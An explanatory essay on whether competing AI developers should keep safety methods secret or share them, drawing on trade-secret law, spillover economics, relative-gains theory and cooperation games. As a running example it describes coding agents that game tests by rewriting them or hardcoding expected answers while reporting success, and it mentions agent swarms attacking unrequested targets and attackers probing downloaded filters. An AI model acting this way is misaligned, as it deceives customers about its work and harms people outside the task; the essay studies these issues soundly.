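# Safety methods as trade secrets: whether competing AI companies should keep or share them

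## What safety methods are and how a company can keep or share them

A safety method is any technique, tool, dataset or procedure meant to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system reliable, to get it to do what its developers and users intend, or to stop people from misusing it. The most capable general-purpose systems come from a small group of companies, the frontier developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which compete for many of the same customers. A bank that wants an AI system to answer its clients will prefer one that does not invent facts or obey a fraudster, so a good safety method can be worth money, and its owner has a reason to keep it from competitors. But if a competitor used the same method, its systems would become safer too, which would benefit even people who never bought anything from either company. The dispute over whether companies should keep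 or share safety methods draws on trade-secret law, the economics of research and the theory of international relations.

### Kinds of safety method

An AI system is built around a model, a large neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which developers set by training. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), written by AI scientists from several countries, divides safety research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening after release. The main kinds of safety method fit roughly into these three groups.

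Training methods shape the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the ones they preferred more likely. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and 31 of them dealt with better ways of using such feedback. Much of this work aims at alignment, which means getting a model to pursue what its developers and users intend, as set out in a written behaviour specification. In constitutional AI, people write a "constitution" of desired behaviour and a model judges outputs against it, which reduces the need for human raters.

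Evaluations are tests, often for dangerous abilities, that help a developer decide whether to release a model. In 2025 three leading developers put stronger safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. Interpretability tools translate a model's weights into concepts that a person can understand. An engineer might use one to check whether a model that gives a false answer internally represents the true one.

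Safeguards are measures around the model that block or detect harmful use or behaviour. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes how developers layer them, training the model to refuse harmful requests and then filtering both its inputs and its outputs. An input filter might stop a request for a nerve-agent recipe before it reaches the model. A monitor may be a second model that reads the record of everything an AI agent did on a company's computers and alerts a person when the agent deletes files that nobody asked it to touch. Incident data are records of what went wrong, such as the exact prompts a user wrote to get past a model's refusals.

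Some of these methods are much easier to sell than others. Human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also made models more helpful, as Delaney and colleagues point out. They see no clear boundary between safety research and capabilities research. A filter against nerve-agent recipes does less for an ordinary paying customer, because most of its benefit goes to other people.

Economists call something a public good if any number of people can use it without leaving less for others and the supplier cannot exclude anybody. Safety methods meet the first condition, since a second company can use a training technique without using it up. Whether they meet the second depends on the owner, who can exclude competitors by keeping the method secret. Economists use the term spillover for the share of the benefit of one company's research that reaches its competitors without payment. If a method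 yields benefits worth 100 million dollars and competitors receive 30 million of that, the spillover is 30 per cent. Large spillovers are welcome once a method exists, but they weaken a company's incentive to pay for inventing it.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a related shortfall, using a game-theoretic model in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms. The provider may invest too little in safety because it is not paid for all of the surplus its safety work creates. The unpaid benefit goes to other parties in the market, but not necessarily to a rival provider, so the model is more relevant to unpaid benefits in general than to spillover in the strict sense. Whether secrecy would fix such a shortfall is contested.

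### Ways to hold or release a method

In US federal law, the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021) treats almost any form of technical or business information, including methods and procedures, as a trade secret if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. A company that keeps its training recipe on restricted servers, binds its staff to confidentiality and wins customers with the result has probably met both. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction, adds that facts an employee learns at work can be trade secrets even if the employee carries them away only in memory, though it distinguishes these from personal skills. This rule is relevant to AI companies because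 their researchers move between rivals. Some AI laws also let companies leave trade secrets out of the safety documents they must publish.

Trade-secret law forbids people to acquire a secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery, espionage or breach of a duty of secrecy. The Code expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation from that category. A competitor may therefore use or publish a method that its own researchers discover, or that it works out by examining a product, without owing the first company anything. According to *Reverse Engineering* (2017), part of an American Bar Association handbook on economic espionage, all state trade-secret laws permit reverse engineering, and the Supreme Court has called it an "essential part of innovation".

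Trade secret law protects confidences, and someone who discovers a method independently has not betrayed one. If the law also stopped independent discoverers, the owner would have a monopoly of unlimited length on an undisclosed idea, while inventors who disclose their ideas in a patent get only a temporary one.

A competitor can learn at least what the product shows about a secret method. Anyone with an account can question a model, note what it refuses and test what a filter blocks. This reveals how the model behaves, but the competitor still has to guess how the company produced that behaviour. Sometimes a competitor may copy part of the behaviour without knowing the method, through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company can forbid this in its terms of service, but its legal case then rests at least partly on contract.

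Unlike a trade secret, a patent requires the inventor to publish a description full enough for a skilled reader to carry out the invention. In return, the inventor can stop others from using it, usually until 20 years after filing, even if they discover it independently. This is an odd result for a safety method, because everyone can study it but competitors cannot use it without a licence. It therefore protects only the customers of the patent holder and its licensees. Patents also suit AI training poorly. American courts refuse patents on abstract ideas, which puts patents on some software methods at risk, and a patent holder would struggle to prove that a rival had used a training method inside the rival's own data centre.

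A company can instead share a method privately with chosen competitors under a confidentiality contract, either for a fee or for free. The method can remain a trade secret because the recipients have a duty to keep it secret, and breaching that duty counts as improper means. The owner decides how much to share, which may include working code and help from its engineers. Other competitors learn at most that a deal exists.

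Once a company publishes a method, it can't make it secret again. A research paper gives competitors the idea and evidence that it works, and the evidence alone is valuable because it helps them avoid dead ends. But the paper may omit the training data, the exact settings and the failed attempts, in which case reproducing the result takes months. Releasing the code shortens that work, and releasing the weights can eliminate it. Many filters are small models, so a competitor who downloads one can use it almost immediately. When a company releases the weights of a whole model (an open-weight model), competitors can run it, retrain it and study its internals.

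Attackers can download the same files and try tricks against a filter in private until one succeeds. Delaney and colleagues give this as a good reason for leaving some research unpublished. They add that interpretability research is relatively unproblematic to publish, whereas some work on how models withstand deliberate attack is safer to withhold.

### Relative gains, for states and for companies

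When a competitor learns a company's safety method, how much the company loses depends on where the two stand relative to each other afterwards. Scholars of international relations use the term "relative gains" for how much one party gains compared with a rival, and "absolute gains" for how much it gains in itself.

The term comes from a debate about cooperation between states. Liberal institutionalists held that states can cooperate even under anarchy, meaning without a government above them, and that the main obstacle is cheating. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied for the rival realist school that they had misunderstood anarchy. He argued that it means both that no one can enforce a treaty and that nothing guarantees a state against attack by another, including a current partner. A state may therefore reject an agreement that would benefit it, and on which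 nobody would cheat, because its partner would benefit more.

Two replies narrowed the claim. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, built a model in which states' concern for relative gains follows from the constraints they face and doesn't have to be assumed in their preferences. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that the concern impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more than two. Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) debated these arguments in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Snidal responded with a further proof that his result about the number of states did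 not depend on the disputed assumptions.

Powell's approach also applies fairly well to companies. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's essay on the debate, compares states to firms. Economists assume that a firm maximises profit whether it faces perfect competition or has a monopoly, and that only its circumstances differ. A state may care about its rival's power itself because that power could threaten its survival, whereas a company cares about a competitor's market share because the shares add up to 100% and its profit depends on its own.

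An example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a company with a safety lead holds 55 of a market of 100, that its one competitor holds 45, and that profit is proportional to sales. If the company shares its method, the two split the market evenly, but the market grows by g per cent because customers trust AI more. The company then sells 50(1 + g/100), and it gains from sharing only if

50(1 + g/100) > 55,

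so only if g is above 10. Take growth of 5 per cent. The company drops from 55 to 52.5 and the competitor climbs from 45 to 52.5, while the two together have 105 where they had 100. Sharing pays for the industry and costs the company that would have to do it. A licence fee can repair this, since at any fee between 2.5 and 7.5 both companies come out ahead. The bar also rises with the lead: a company that holds 60 needs growth of more than 20 per cent.

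Suppose a state is in the company's place and counts k extra points for every point by which it leads its rival. Keeping the method is then worth 55 + 10k to the state and sharing it is worth 50(1 + g/100), so sharing is better only if g exceeds 10 + 20k. If k is 1, growth must exceed 30 per cent. A state that cared only about its lead would refuse to share at any rate of growth. A state also couldn't count on a court to collect a licence fee, whereas companies under the same legal system usually can.

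This simple example assumes that the safety method alone explains the company's lead and that sharing it eliminates the lead, neither of which need be true. It also ignores the chance that the competitor finds the method independently, as the law allows. That chance reduces the company's expected gain or loss from sharing, but not the growth required. If the competitor has an even chance of finding the method at once, the expected gain or loss is halved, but growth must still exceed 10 per cent. The variable g can include losses avoided as well as new business. If an accident at the competitor would frighten customers away from AI altogether, the market that sharing preserves counts towards the 10 per cent.

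People hold three views, because they weigh these quantities differently or disagree about what a company owes to those outside the market. The first is that a company may keep its safety methods as a competitive advantage. People who hold this view rely on a race to the top, in which a company with visibly better safety practices pushes its competitors to match them. The second is that companies should share their safety methods with competitors, because a dangerous failure harms the public whichever company's model causes it. The third is that the choice should be made separately for each method, according to what disclosing it would give to competitors, attackers and everyone else.

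## The case for treating safety methods as a competitive advantage

The argument for keeping a safety method secret is that a safer model is more useful, so customers will pay more for it. The extra income pays for more safety research, and competitors then have to invest in safety themselves or lose business. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has publicly defended most of these claims, but as a case for competing on safety rather than for secrecy.

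A coding agent is an AI system that writes and changes software for a customer, usually working until the software passes a set of automatic tests. Some agents cheat on these tests. An agent repairing a sales tax program may rewrite the test so that any answer passes, or add a line that returns the expected figure whenever the test's inputs appear. The customer sees that every test has passed and installs a program that still gets the tax wrong. Suppose company A finds a training method that stops nearly all of this cheating, and its rival, company B, has no comparable method.

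### Why safety might sell

A's customers would want the fix for practical reasons, whatever they think about the dangers of AI. Amodei makes a similar point about interpretability tools in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He writes that many high-stakes financial and safety-critical businesses do not use AI because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour and a few mistakes could do great harm. The law can also be an obstacle, because a mortgage lender may have to explain its decisions and cannot do so with a model that nobody understands. Tools that might catch a deceptive model could therefore also open new markets.

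Anthropic's leaders say customers already reward safety. WIRED's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* quotes Amodei, the company's president, as saying in an interview, "No one says 'we want a less safe product.'" Her brother Dario told Fortune (2026) that putting safety first had assured corporate buyers that Anthropic's models were less risky than its competitors'. Both were describing their own product, so their remarks are better evidence of the company's strategy than of what buyers do.

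If customers do pay, a profitable fix gives A's managers a reason to fund the next one. But a company can also fund safety research without an exclusive product to sell, as Anthropic did with interpretability, its best-known safety research. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an early 2025 event at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Amodei said that interpretability had no commercial value for the first four years. Anthropic paid for a team throughout and published all of its work because it regarded the research as a public good. A defender of the commercial argument could reply that this funding depends on patient investors and may be harder to sustain in a company that sells shares to the public, as Anthropic was preparing to do when it filed its share prospectus in October 2026.

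In the 2025 essay, Amodei also encourages Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, and he adds a commercial threat. Anthropic will try to use interpretability to create "a unique advantage", especially in industries that value explanations highly, and any competitor that dislikes the prospect "should invest more in interpretability" too. A footnote helps explain why he appeals to competition. He doubts that even companies in democracies could slow down to address the risks, given how much money AI can make, so he has reason to look for ways to make the market reward safety.

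### What the fix earns, and what a rival can learn

Say that A and B each have 1,000 business customers, and that each customer gives its agent 1,000 tasks a month. Without the fix an agent cheats on 50 of them, and each cheat costs the customer 400 dollars to find and repair. A's method cuts the number to 5. This saves each customer

45 × 400 = 18,000 dollars a month,

so A can raise its price by 10,000 dollars and leave the customer 8,000 better off. From its existing customers alone A earns an extra 10 million dollars a month. Suppose also that the research cost 30 million and that competition wipes out the higher price as soon as B has an equally good fix. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the length of A's lead.

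If A keeps the method secret and B needs 12 months to find its own, A earns 120 million dollars, or 90 million after the cost of the research. If A publishes enough detail for B to adopt the method in two months, A earns 20 million and loses 10 million after the same cost. Publishing may bring other benefits, such as recruits and a good reputation among researchers, but they would have to be worth 100 million to make up the difference.

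A patent's value depends on whether A can prove how B trained its agent. The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, so A can still earn its 120 million in the first year. By the time the application appears, B has its own fix. If B's fix is the same, A could demand a licence fee once it holds the patent, but only with that proof. Without it, the patent earns nothing extra and might cost A money. If B would have needed three years to find the method alone, secrecy would have earned A 360 million, but the published application lets B catch up in month 20, which limits A to 200 million. With proof, the patent could be worth more than secrecy.

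B can also learn from A's product. Its engineers can open an account, give A's agent tasks with tests that no honest program could pass, and count how often the agent reports failure. They would learn that the problem has a solution and roughly how good A's solution is. They could also check for side effects, such as the agent giving up on hard tasks it could have finished. But they would not know how A did it. A might have locked the test files during training so that tampering never earned a reward, used a second model to spot and penalise cheating, or removed examples of cheating from the training data. All of these could produce a similar agent, and B would have to try them one by one. B could also try distillation, which would mean training its own model on records of A's agent working honestly.

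### The race to the top

In a late 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Amodei called his wider strategy a "race to the top", in which competitors copy a good practice because customers, the public and job candidates like it. His main example was interpretability. One of Anthropic's first teams, led by co-founder Chris Olah, worked on it, and the company shared the results. Amodei said other companies then took it up, some because the work inspired them and some because they did not want to look less responsible. He used to ask new recruits to tell the employers they had turned down why they chose Anthropic, and he said interpretability teams soon appeared elsewhere.

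He acknowledged that this imitation "takes away our competitive advantage", so Anthropic has to invent something new. But he said the strategy has succeeded if another company copies a good practice and wins because of it.

The best-documented case of copying is the responsible scaling policy (RSP), which commits a developer to stronger safeguards as its models gain more dangerous abilities. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. In a review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies have built filters like its own to block help with biological weapons. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies with similar frameworks. The timing fits Amodei's account, but Anthropic is judging its own influence, and some of these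 companies might have written such policies anyway.

Companies can also copy a competitor's retreat from its safety commitments. In the same review, Anthropic concluded that a single company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place, so it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. GovAI preferred this to promises that Anthropic would not keep, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

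Amodei does not think that example is enough. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he said that if three companies out of five behave safely, the other two can still cause the danger, and that without outside oversight nobody can count on companies to keep voluntary promises. In his interpretability essay he proposes a law requiring developers to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He expects this to help companies learn from one another and to show which are behaving more responsibly. The essay thus contains both a plan for an exclusive advantage and a call for disclosure, which are compatible if companies must disclose which tests they run but can keep the technique behind them secret.

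In October 2026 Amodei defended the strategy against Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin was dissatisfied with Anthropic's response to criticism of a leaked AI bill Anthropic had drafted, and he listed nine reasons he doubted the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the list, which includes deals for $500 billion of computing power and a new version of the scaling policy that dropped a commitment to slow down or stop alone if Anthropic could not give enough assurance about the risks.

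Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) describes the two that most directly affected its products. Anthropic had its powerful Mythos models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when stronger safeguards against cyberattacks were ready. Amodei thought the delay had probably used up much of a several-month lead. He also said that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are so strict that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point for their own models.

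Four of the other decisions concerned government: Anthropic's support for SB 53 (a Californian AI safety law), its support for export controls, an essay on AI policy, and a clash with the Pentagon. The remaining three were to refuse sales to companies under Chinese control, publish extensive reports on its models, and contribute 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund. Amodei described four of Calvin's complaints as ordinary business and defended the changes to the scaling policy. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the issues in the last three complaints better.

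Mowshowitz agrees that the nine decisions were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. The decisions are reasonable evidence that the company will spend money on safety, but much weaker evidence that safety is profitable, since Amodei chose them because they cost money. The biological safeguards even count against the commercial argument, because their strictness gave competitors a selling point.

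Amodei also told Calvin that the race to the top works far better when the company setting the example is at the frontier. This gives A another reason to keep its fix, since the income helps it stay at the frontier, where competitors pay attention to it. Critics distrust this part of the strategy most. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) warns that a belief in staying ahead makes compromises on safety easier to justify. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei's warning that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the commercial race.

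### Copying and exclusivity

A race to the top needs competitors to copy good methods, but copying ends an exclusive advantage. Interpretability research and scaling policies spread after Anthropic published them. If it had kept its interpretability research secret, other companies would have had less to copy and less reason to believe the work was worth doing. Amodei's success stories therefore support publishing at least as much as they support competition, and they do little to justify A keeping its fix secret.

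The conflict is milder if the advantage is temporary. In Amodei's account, a company leads for a while, the others catch up, and the leader looks for something new. A's lead lasts 12 months, but A needs only three to recover the $30 million it spent. During the other nine months, B's agents still cheat on 45 more tasks per customer per month than A's do, which adds up to 405,000 faulty pieces of work if B's customers stay. But A's successful project may also have to pay for failures. If A funds four projects at $30 million each and only one works, it needs the full 12 months to break even. A lead long enough to pay for the research may therefore be too long for B's customers, and nothing in the market prevents this.

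Another possible answer is for A to announce a result, such as its agent's cheating rate, and keep its training method secret. A has to announce something anyway, because customers will not pay extra for an improvement they have not heard about. B's customers would then ask for the same improvement, and B's managers would know it was possible, but B would lack the means to respond quickly.

How far this resolves the conflict depends on what A announces. Competitors can learn most of what they need to write a scaling policy by reading A's, but they learn almost nothing about how to train an honest agent from its cheating rate. The announcement must also be believable. A might have trained its agent on the same kinds of test that it used to measure the cheating, and the agent could still cheat on other kinds. Because the agent is on sale, customers can check by running their own tests. They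 couldn't check a claim about a monitor that A uses only inside the company. Competitors would feel less pressure to match a result that nobody outside A can confirm.

The value of secrecy also depends on how much of the advantage comes from the method itself. In the 2024 interview Amodei said that when Anthropic is better at training models, the reason is not usually a "secret magic method". It may have better infrastructure, cleaner data, or more practice at combining known methods. He was talking about training in general, but the same may be true of many safety methods. If so, A could publish its idea and keep part of its lead while B learned to make the idea work. If that took B six months instead of two, A would earn 60 million dollars and cover the cost of its research, but B's customers would wait four months longer to benefit from the published idea.

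Staff accounts suggest that developers leave some safety work unpublished, and a defender of the practice can argue that the duplicated effort has some value. If B expects A to publish everything, it can employ a few engineers to apply A's papers. If A withholds its methods, B has to hire people who can solve the problem themselves, and they will still be there when the next problem appears. They will also know B's own models, where A's method might not work. They may find a different fix with different weaknesses, which would be useful if A's turned out to have a serious flaw. If B is losing $10 million of business a month, a team that costs $30 million pays for itself by finding a fix three months sooner.

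This argument assumes that B will respond by doing research. B could instead cut its price by 8,000 dollars a month per customer, which would cancel the advantage of switching to A, or it could try to hire A's researchers. A company also doesn't have to withhold its work to get competitors to build teams. According to Amodei, interpretability teams appeared at other companies while Anthropic was publishing its research, and a competitor needs some of its own experts even to use a published method well.

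The pressure on B also depends on whether customers want the method. They want a coding agent that does not cheat. But if A invented a better filter against help with biological weapons, B would lose few customers without it and might gain some who found A's filter annoying. B might still build one because it feared blame or regulation, but A's secrecy would add no commercial pressure to do so. Keeping such a filter secret would also protect little income for A.

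## The case for sharing safety methods with competitors

Suppose company A builds a better filter against requests for help with biological weapons and keeps it secret. Someone refused by A's model can take the same request to company B's. If B's model is about as capable and its filter is worse, A has protected almost nobody. People who want companies to share safety methods often argue from cases like this. They also argue that secrecy wastes research effort, and that an accident at one company can drive customers away from all of them.

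### Harm to people outside the market

A car with faulty brakes can injure a pedestrian as well as the driver. Economists call the pedestrian's injury an externality because it falls on someone who took no part in the car's sale. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, describes many harms from AI as externalities and classes them as a market failure. Its example is fake intimate imagery, which harms the victims but not the developer. Companies have less reason to pay to prevent a harm when it is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A developer that holds back a model for more testing may also lose customers to a less cautious one.

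Very large harms make the problem worse. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that a company cannot pay out more than it has, so it may give too little weight to a disaster that would cost more.

Bengio and colleagues don't recommend a policy, and their diagnosis could support stricter liability or a new law as well as it supports sharing. The case for sharing also requires the claim that the danger to the public depends mostly on the developers with the worst safeguards. Amodei comes close to making this claim in his remark about two careless companies out of five.

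For deliberate misuse the claim is nearly right, because an attacker can choose the most poorly guarded model that is capable enough. Accidents work differently, since each company adds its own risk to the total. Say that four companies each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a serious accident in a year and a fifth has a 20 per cent chance. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is

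1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.80 ≈ 0.23.

Halving the careless company's risk cuts the total from about 23 per cent to between 13 and 14 per cent, while halving one careful company's risk leaves it at about 23 per cent. The same method therefore does far more good at the careless company than at another careful one.

But the company receiving a filter has to want to use it. It may already know how to build a good one and leave it out because it annoys customers, and then a free copy changes little. Sharing helps most when a company is willing but behind, and would spend $1 million to install a method but not $30 million and a year to invent it. Sharing also does little about open-weight models, since anyone running one can switch the filter off.

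### Duplicated work and guesswork

If five companies each spend $30 million developing much the same method to stop their coding agents cheating on tests, they spend $150 million in total. If the first to finish shared its method, the others could put up to $120 million towards unsolved problems, minus the cost of adapting the method to their own models. Customers of the slower companies would also get the fix sooner.

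The strongest argument for secrecy is that companies repeating each other's work may find different fixes. Bengio and colleagues warn that when many applications depend on one AI model, a fault in the model can spread to all of them, and that even separately developed models may share weaknesses. They are writing about models, but the same would be true of a filter that five companies had copied from one another, because a trick that beat one copy would probably beat the others. Some duplication is therefore useful. But this doesn't justify making each company repeat the others' failed experiments, because one company could tell another which approaches failed without making it adopt the one that worked.

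Secrecy also affects academics, auditors and government scientists who study AI from outside. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems they found during development and how their models did on internal tests, but they disclose only part of this. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that developers have legitimate reasons, including security and protecting intellectual property. But outsiders may need the missing details to judge a model's safety. For example, researchers have shown that removing certain material from the training data can prevent a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. An auditor who does not know what a company removed may be unable to tell whether its model lacks that knowledge or has it and refuses to reveal it, and a model that lacks it is much harder to trick into giving dangerous answers.

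Publishing the method would only partly solve this. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues expect the largest training runs to pass $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing at their recent rate. Few outsiders could repeat the work at full scale even with complete instructions, so most would also need access to the company's models. If A gives its method to B under a confidentiality contract, the two companies stop duplicating each other's work, but outsiders learn nothing. The interests of outside researchers are therefore a reason to publish, but hardly a reason for competitors to share methods privately.

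### A shared reputation

The remaining argument is that sharing is in a company's own financial interest, assuming customers cannot easily tell which company is safer. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect, and add that customers who cannot judge a system's risk cannot factor that risk into what they will pay.

Customers have much more trouble comparing the safety of AI agents when failures are rare. By trying each agent on a few hundred tasks, a customer can distinguish one that cheats on 50 tasks in 1,000 from one that cheats on 5 in 1,000. But company B's agent might do something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, and company A's once in a million. A customer who tries each on 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no disaster from B's agent and a 99 per cent chance of seeing none from A's. Most customers would see no disaster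 from either and couldn't tell which was safer. When B's agent eventually wrecks a client's records, customers have little reason to believe A's assurance that its agent is ten times safer, and they may put off using AI at all.

A would then gain from making B safer. Take five equal companies, each with a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident in a year, and suppose that an accident at any of them costs every one of them $500 million in lost business. A safety method halves the chance at each company that uses it. If A alone uses it, A avoids an expected loss of

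0.01 × 500 = 5 million dollars a year.

If A also gives the method to the other four, A avoids another $20 million. A therefore gains by sharing whenever exclusive use is worth less than $20 million a year. On these figures A would share its biological weapons filter, which brings in little income, and keep its fix for cheating agents, which earned it $10 million a month.

By the same figures, companies would still spend too little on safety. Once all five use the method, they save $125 million a year in total, but A saves only $25 million. If the method costs $30 million to develop and is out of date after a year, no company will pay for it alone, although together they would be $95 million better off. Such an industry would share many of its existing methods but develop too few new ones. These figures also leave out the harm to the public.

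Nuclear power is the usual precedent. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies created and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which evaluates plants and shares the results within the industry. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) cites this as a case of companies cooperating because one failure had hurt them all.

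The evidence for AI is thinner. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) cites an October 2026 Axios report that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for a public and political revolt after a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack. OpenAI said its exercises covered a range of scenarios and that it treated none as inevitable. The planning suggests that executives expect the blame to spread, but they seem to fear politicians at least as much as losing customers. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk after one researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic in September. The attention extended beyond Anthropic, but several chief executives were calling for a slowdown at the same time, and public attention is weak evidence of lost sales.

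Failures at one company influence others. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reports that Amodei now wants AI progress to slow down, and that one of his two reasons is the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei was reacting as a worried competitor, though, and customers might react differently.

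Customers might even leave B for A, as predicted in the case for competing on safety. Better public information about safety would make this more likely, because customers could tell the companies apart. Such information would help the race to the top and weaken a company's selfish reason for sharing.

### When companies cooperate

Much of the cooperative view comes from a 2019 paper by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time. In their sense, a company "cooperates" if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, even if it competes in everything else. They recommend four strategies: working together on shared research problems, correcting mistaken beliefs, opening AI development to more oversight and rewarding high standards. One of the mistaken beliefs they list is "an unwarranted focus on relative gains", the concern that makes a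 company with a safety lead reluctant to share its methods.

They describe the problem with a simple game. Let p be the probability, in A's estimate, that B will be careful. A receives a if both companies are careful, b if only A is, c if only B is, and d if neither is. It is rational for A to be careful if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Suppose that A's payoff is 10 if both companies are careful (a), 2 if only A is (b), 8 if only B is (c) and 4 if neither is (d). A should then be careful if it thinks B is more likely than not to be careful too. If b rose to 3, A should be careful as long as it thought the chance of B being careful was more than one in three. But if c rose to 12, A would do better by cutting corners, however much it trusted B to be careful.

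Each term in the inequality corresponds to a condition that favours cooperation. Companies are more likely to be careful if they trust one another to be careful, gain a lot when all of them are, and lose little when a rival is not. It also helps if they gain little by cutting corners alone, and if everyone suffers when nobody is careful. OpenAI's summary illustrates some of these conditions with ordinary products. A manufacturer of USB connectors gains little by ignoring the standard, because its connectors would not fit most devices. Electronics companies that switched to lead-free solder for the European market lost little if a rival did not switch, because the rival could not sell there.

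Sharing a safety method can improve several of these terms at once. If A gives B a method that takes few resources to use, B has less to gain by skimping on safety, and A has more reason to expect B to be careful. Sharing the method is also some evidence of A's intentions. Askell and colleagues think trust can build on itself in this way, and they warn that distrust can too.

Askell and colleagues' own examples suggest that cooperation needs more than goodwill. Experts generally rate INPO as more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be because a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, monitors INPO's programme and can impose real penalties. They also expect cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are closely matched. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,171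 employees of frontier AI companies, describes each company as "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

OpenAI had already made a promise about sharing in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. In the version on its website in June 2026, OpenAI commits to doing research that makes artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe and to "driving the broad adoption of such research across the AI ...". It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI expects to do less traditional publishing because of safety and security concerns, but expects sharing safety research to become more important. It also promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does.

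The Charter gives no commercial exception for safety research, but it doesn't specify how much detail OpenAI will share, or when. The Charter's current status is also uncertain. In April, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five new principles, with no pledge to share safety research and no promise to stop competing. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did write that he expects periods when the company will need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious alignment or safety problems before it goes further. In its public policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) named the five principles as the ones that guide its work. The older, more specific promise was still on the website, but anyone trying to hold OpenAI to it would have to explain why the newer list omits it.

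### Distrust between rivals

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead an internal research infrastructure team, and resigned about three months before he published a letter to former colleagues in November 2026. In the letter, which he updated on 1 December, he argues that Anthropic's reason for existing gives it a motive to think badly of its competitors. The company justifies building ever more capable models largely by saying that it does not trust others to lead. If its leaders came to think better of OpenAI, that justification would weaken. He felt the same pressure, because the more he saw other companies come to share Anthropic's concerns, the harder it was to dismiss the thought that his own work had done harm. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) quotes him as calling his earlier attitude to Altman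 "far too cynical".

Zarkesh thinks this distrust has hampered cooperation between companies and between countries. He also thinks it threatens the race to the top. In a passage quoted by EconoTimes, he says it is hard to lead people by example after alienating them. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) had already described Anthropic as the most isolated of the leading AI companies, although the strained relationships it listed were with developers, policymakers and partners.

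He believes that Anthropic selects altruistic people and that Amodei cares deeply about the world. He praises the company's alignment research, its work on regulation and the precedents it has set for transparency. He also praises its recent sacrifices, such as embedding external evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. He calls OpenAI's publication of closely guarded training figures an "olive branch", but accepts that OpenAI may prefer measures that suit its own competitive position.

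Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to a Business Insider report cited in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026). In September, Coxon had told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has already given in to that pressure, and cites its scaling policy, which no longer commits it to pausing on its own. Zarkesh had worked there for nearly two years and Coxon for four months.

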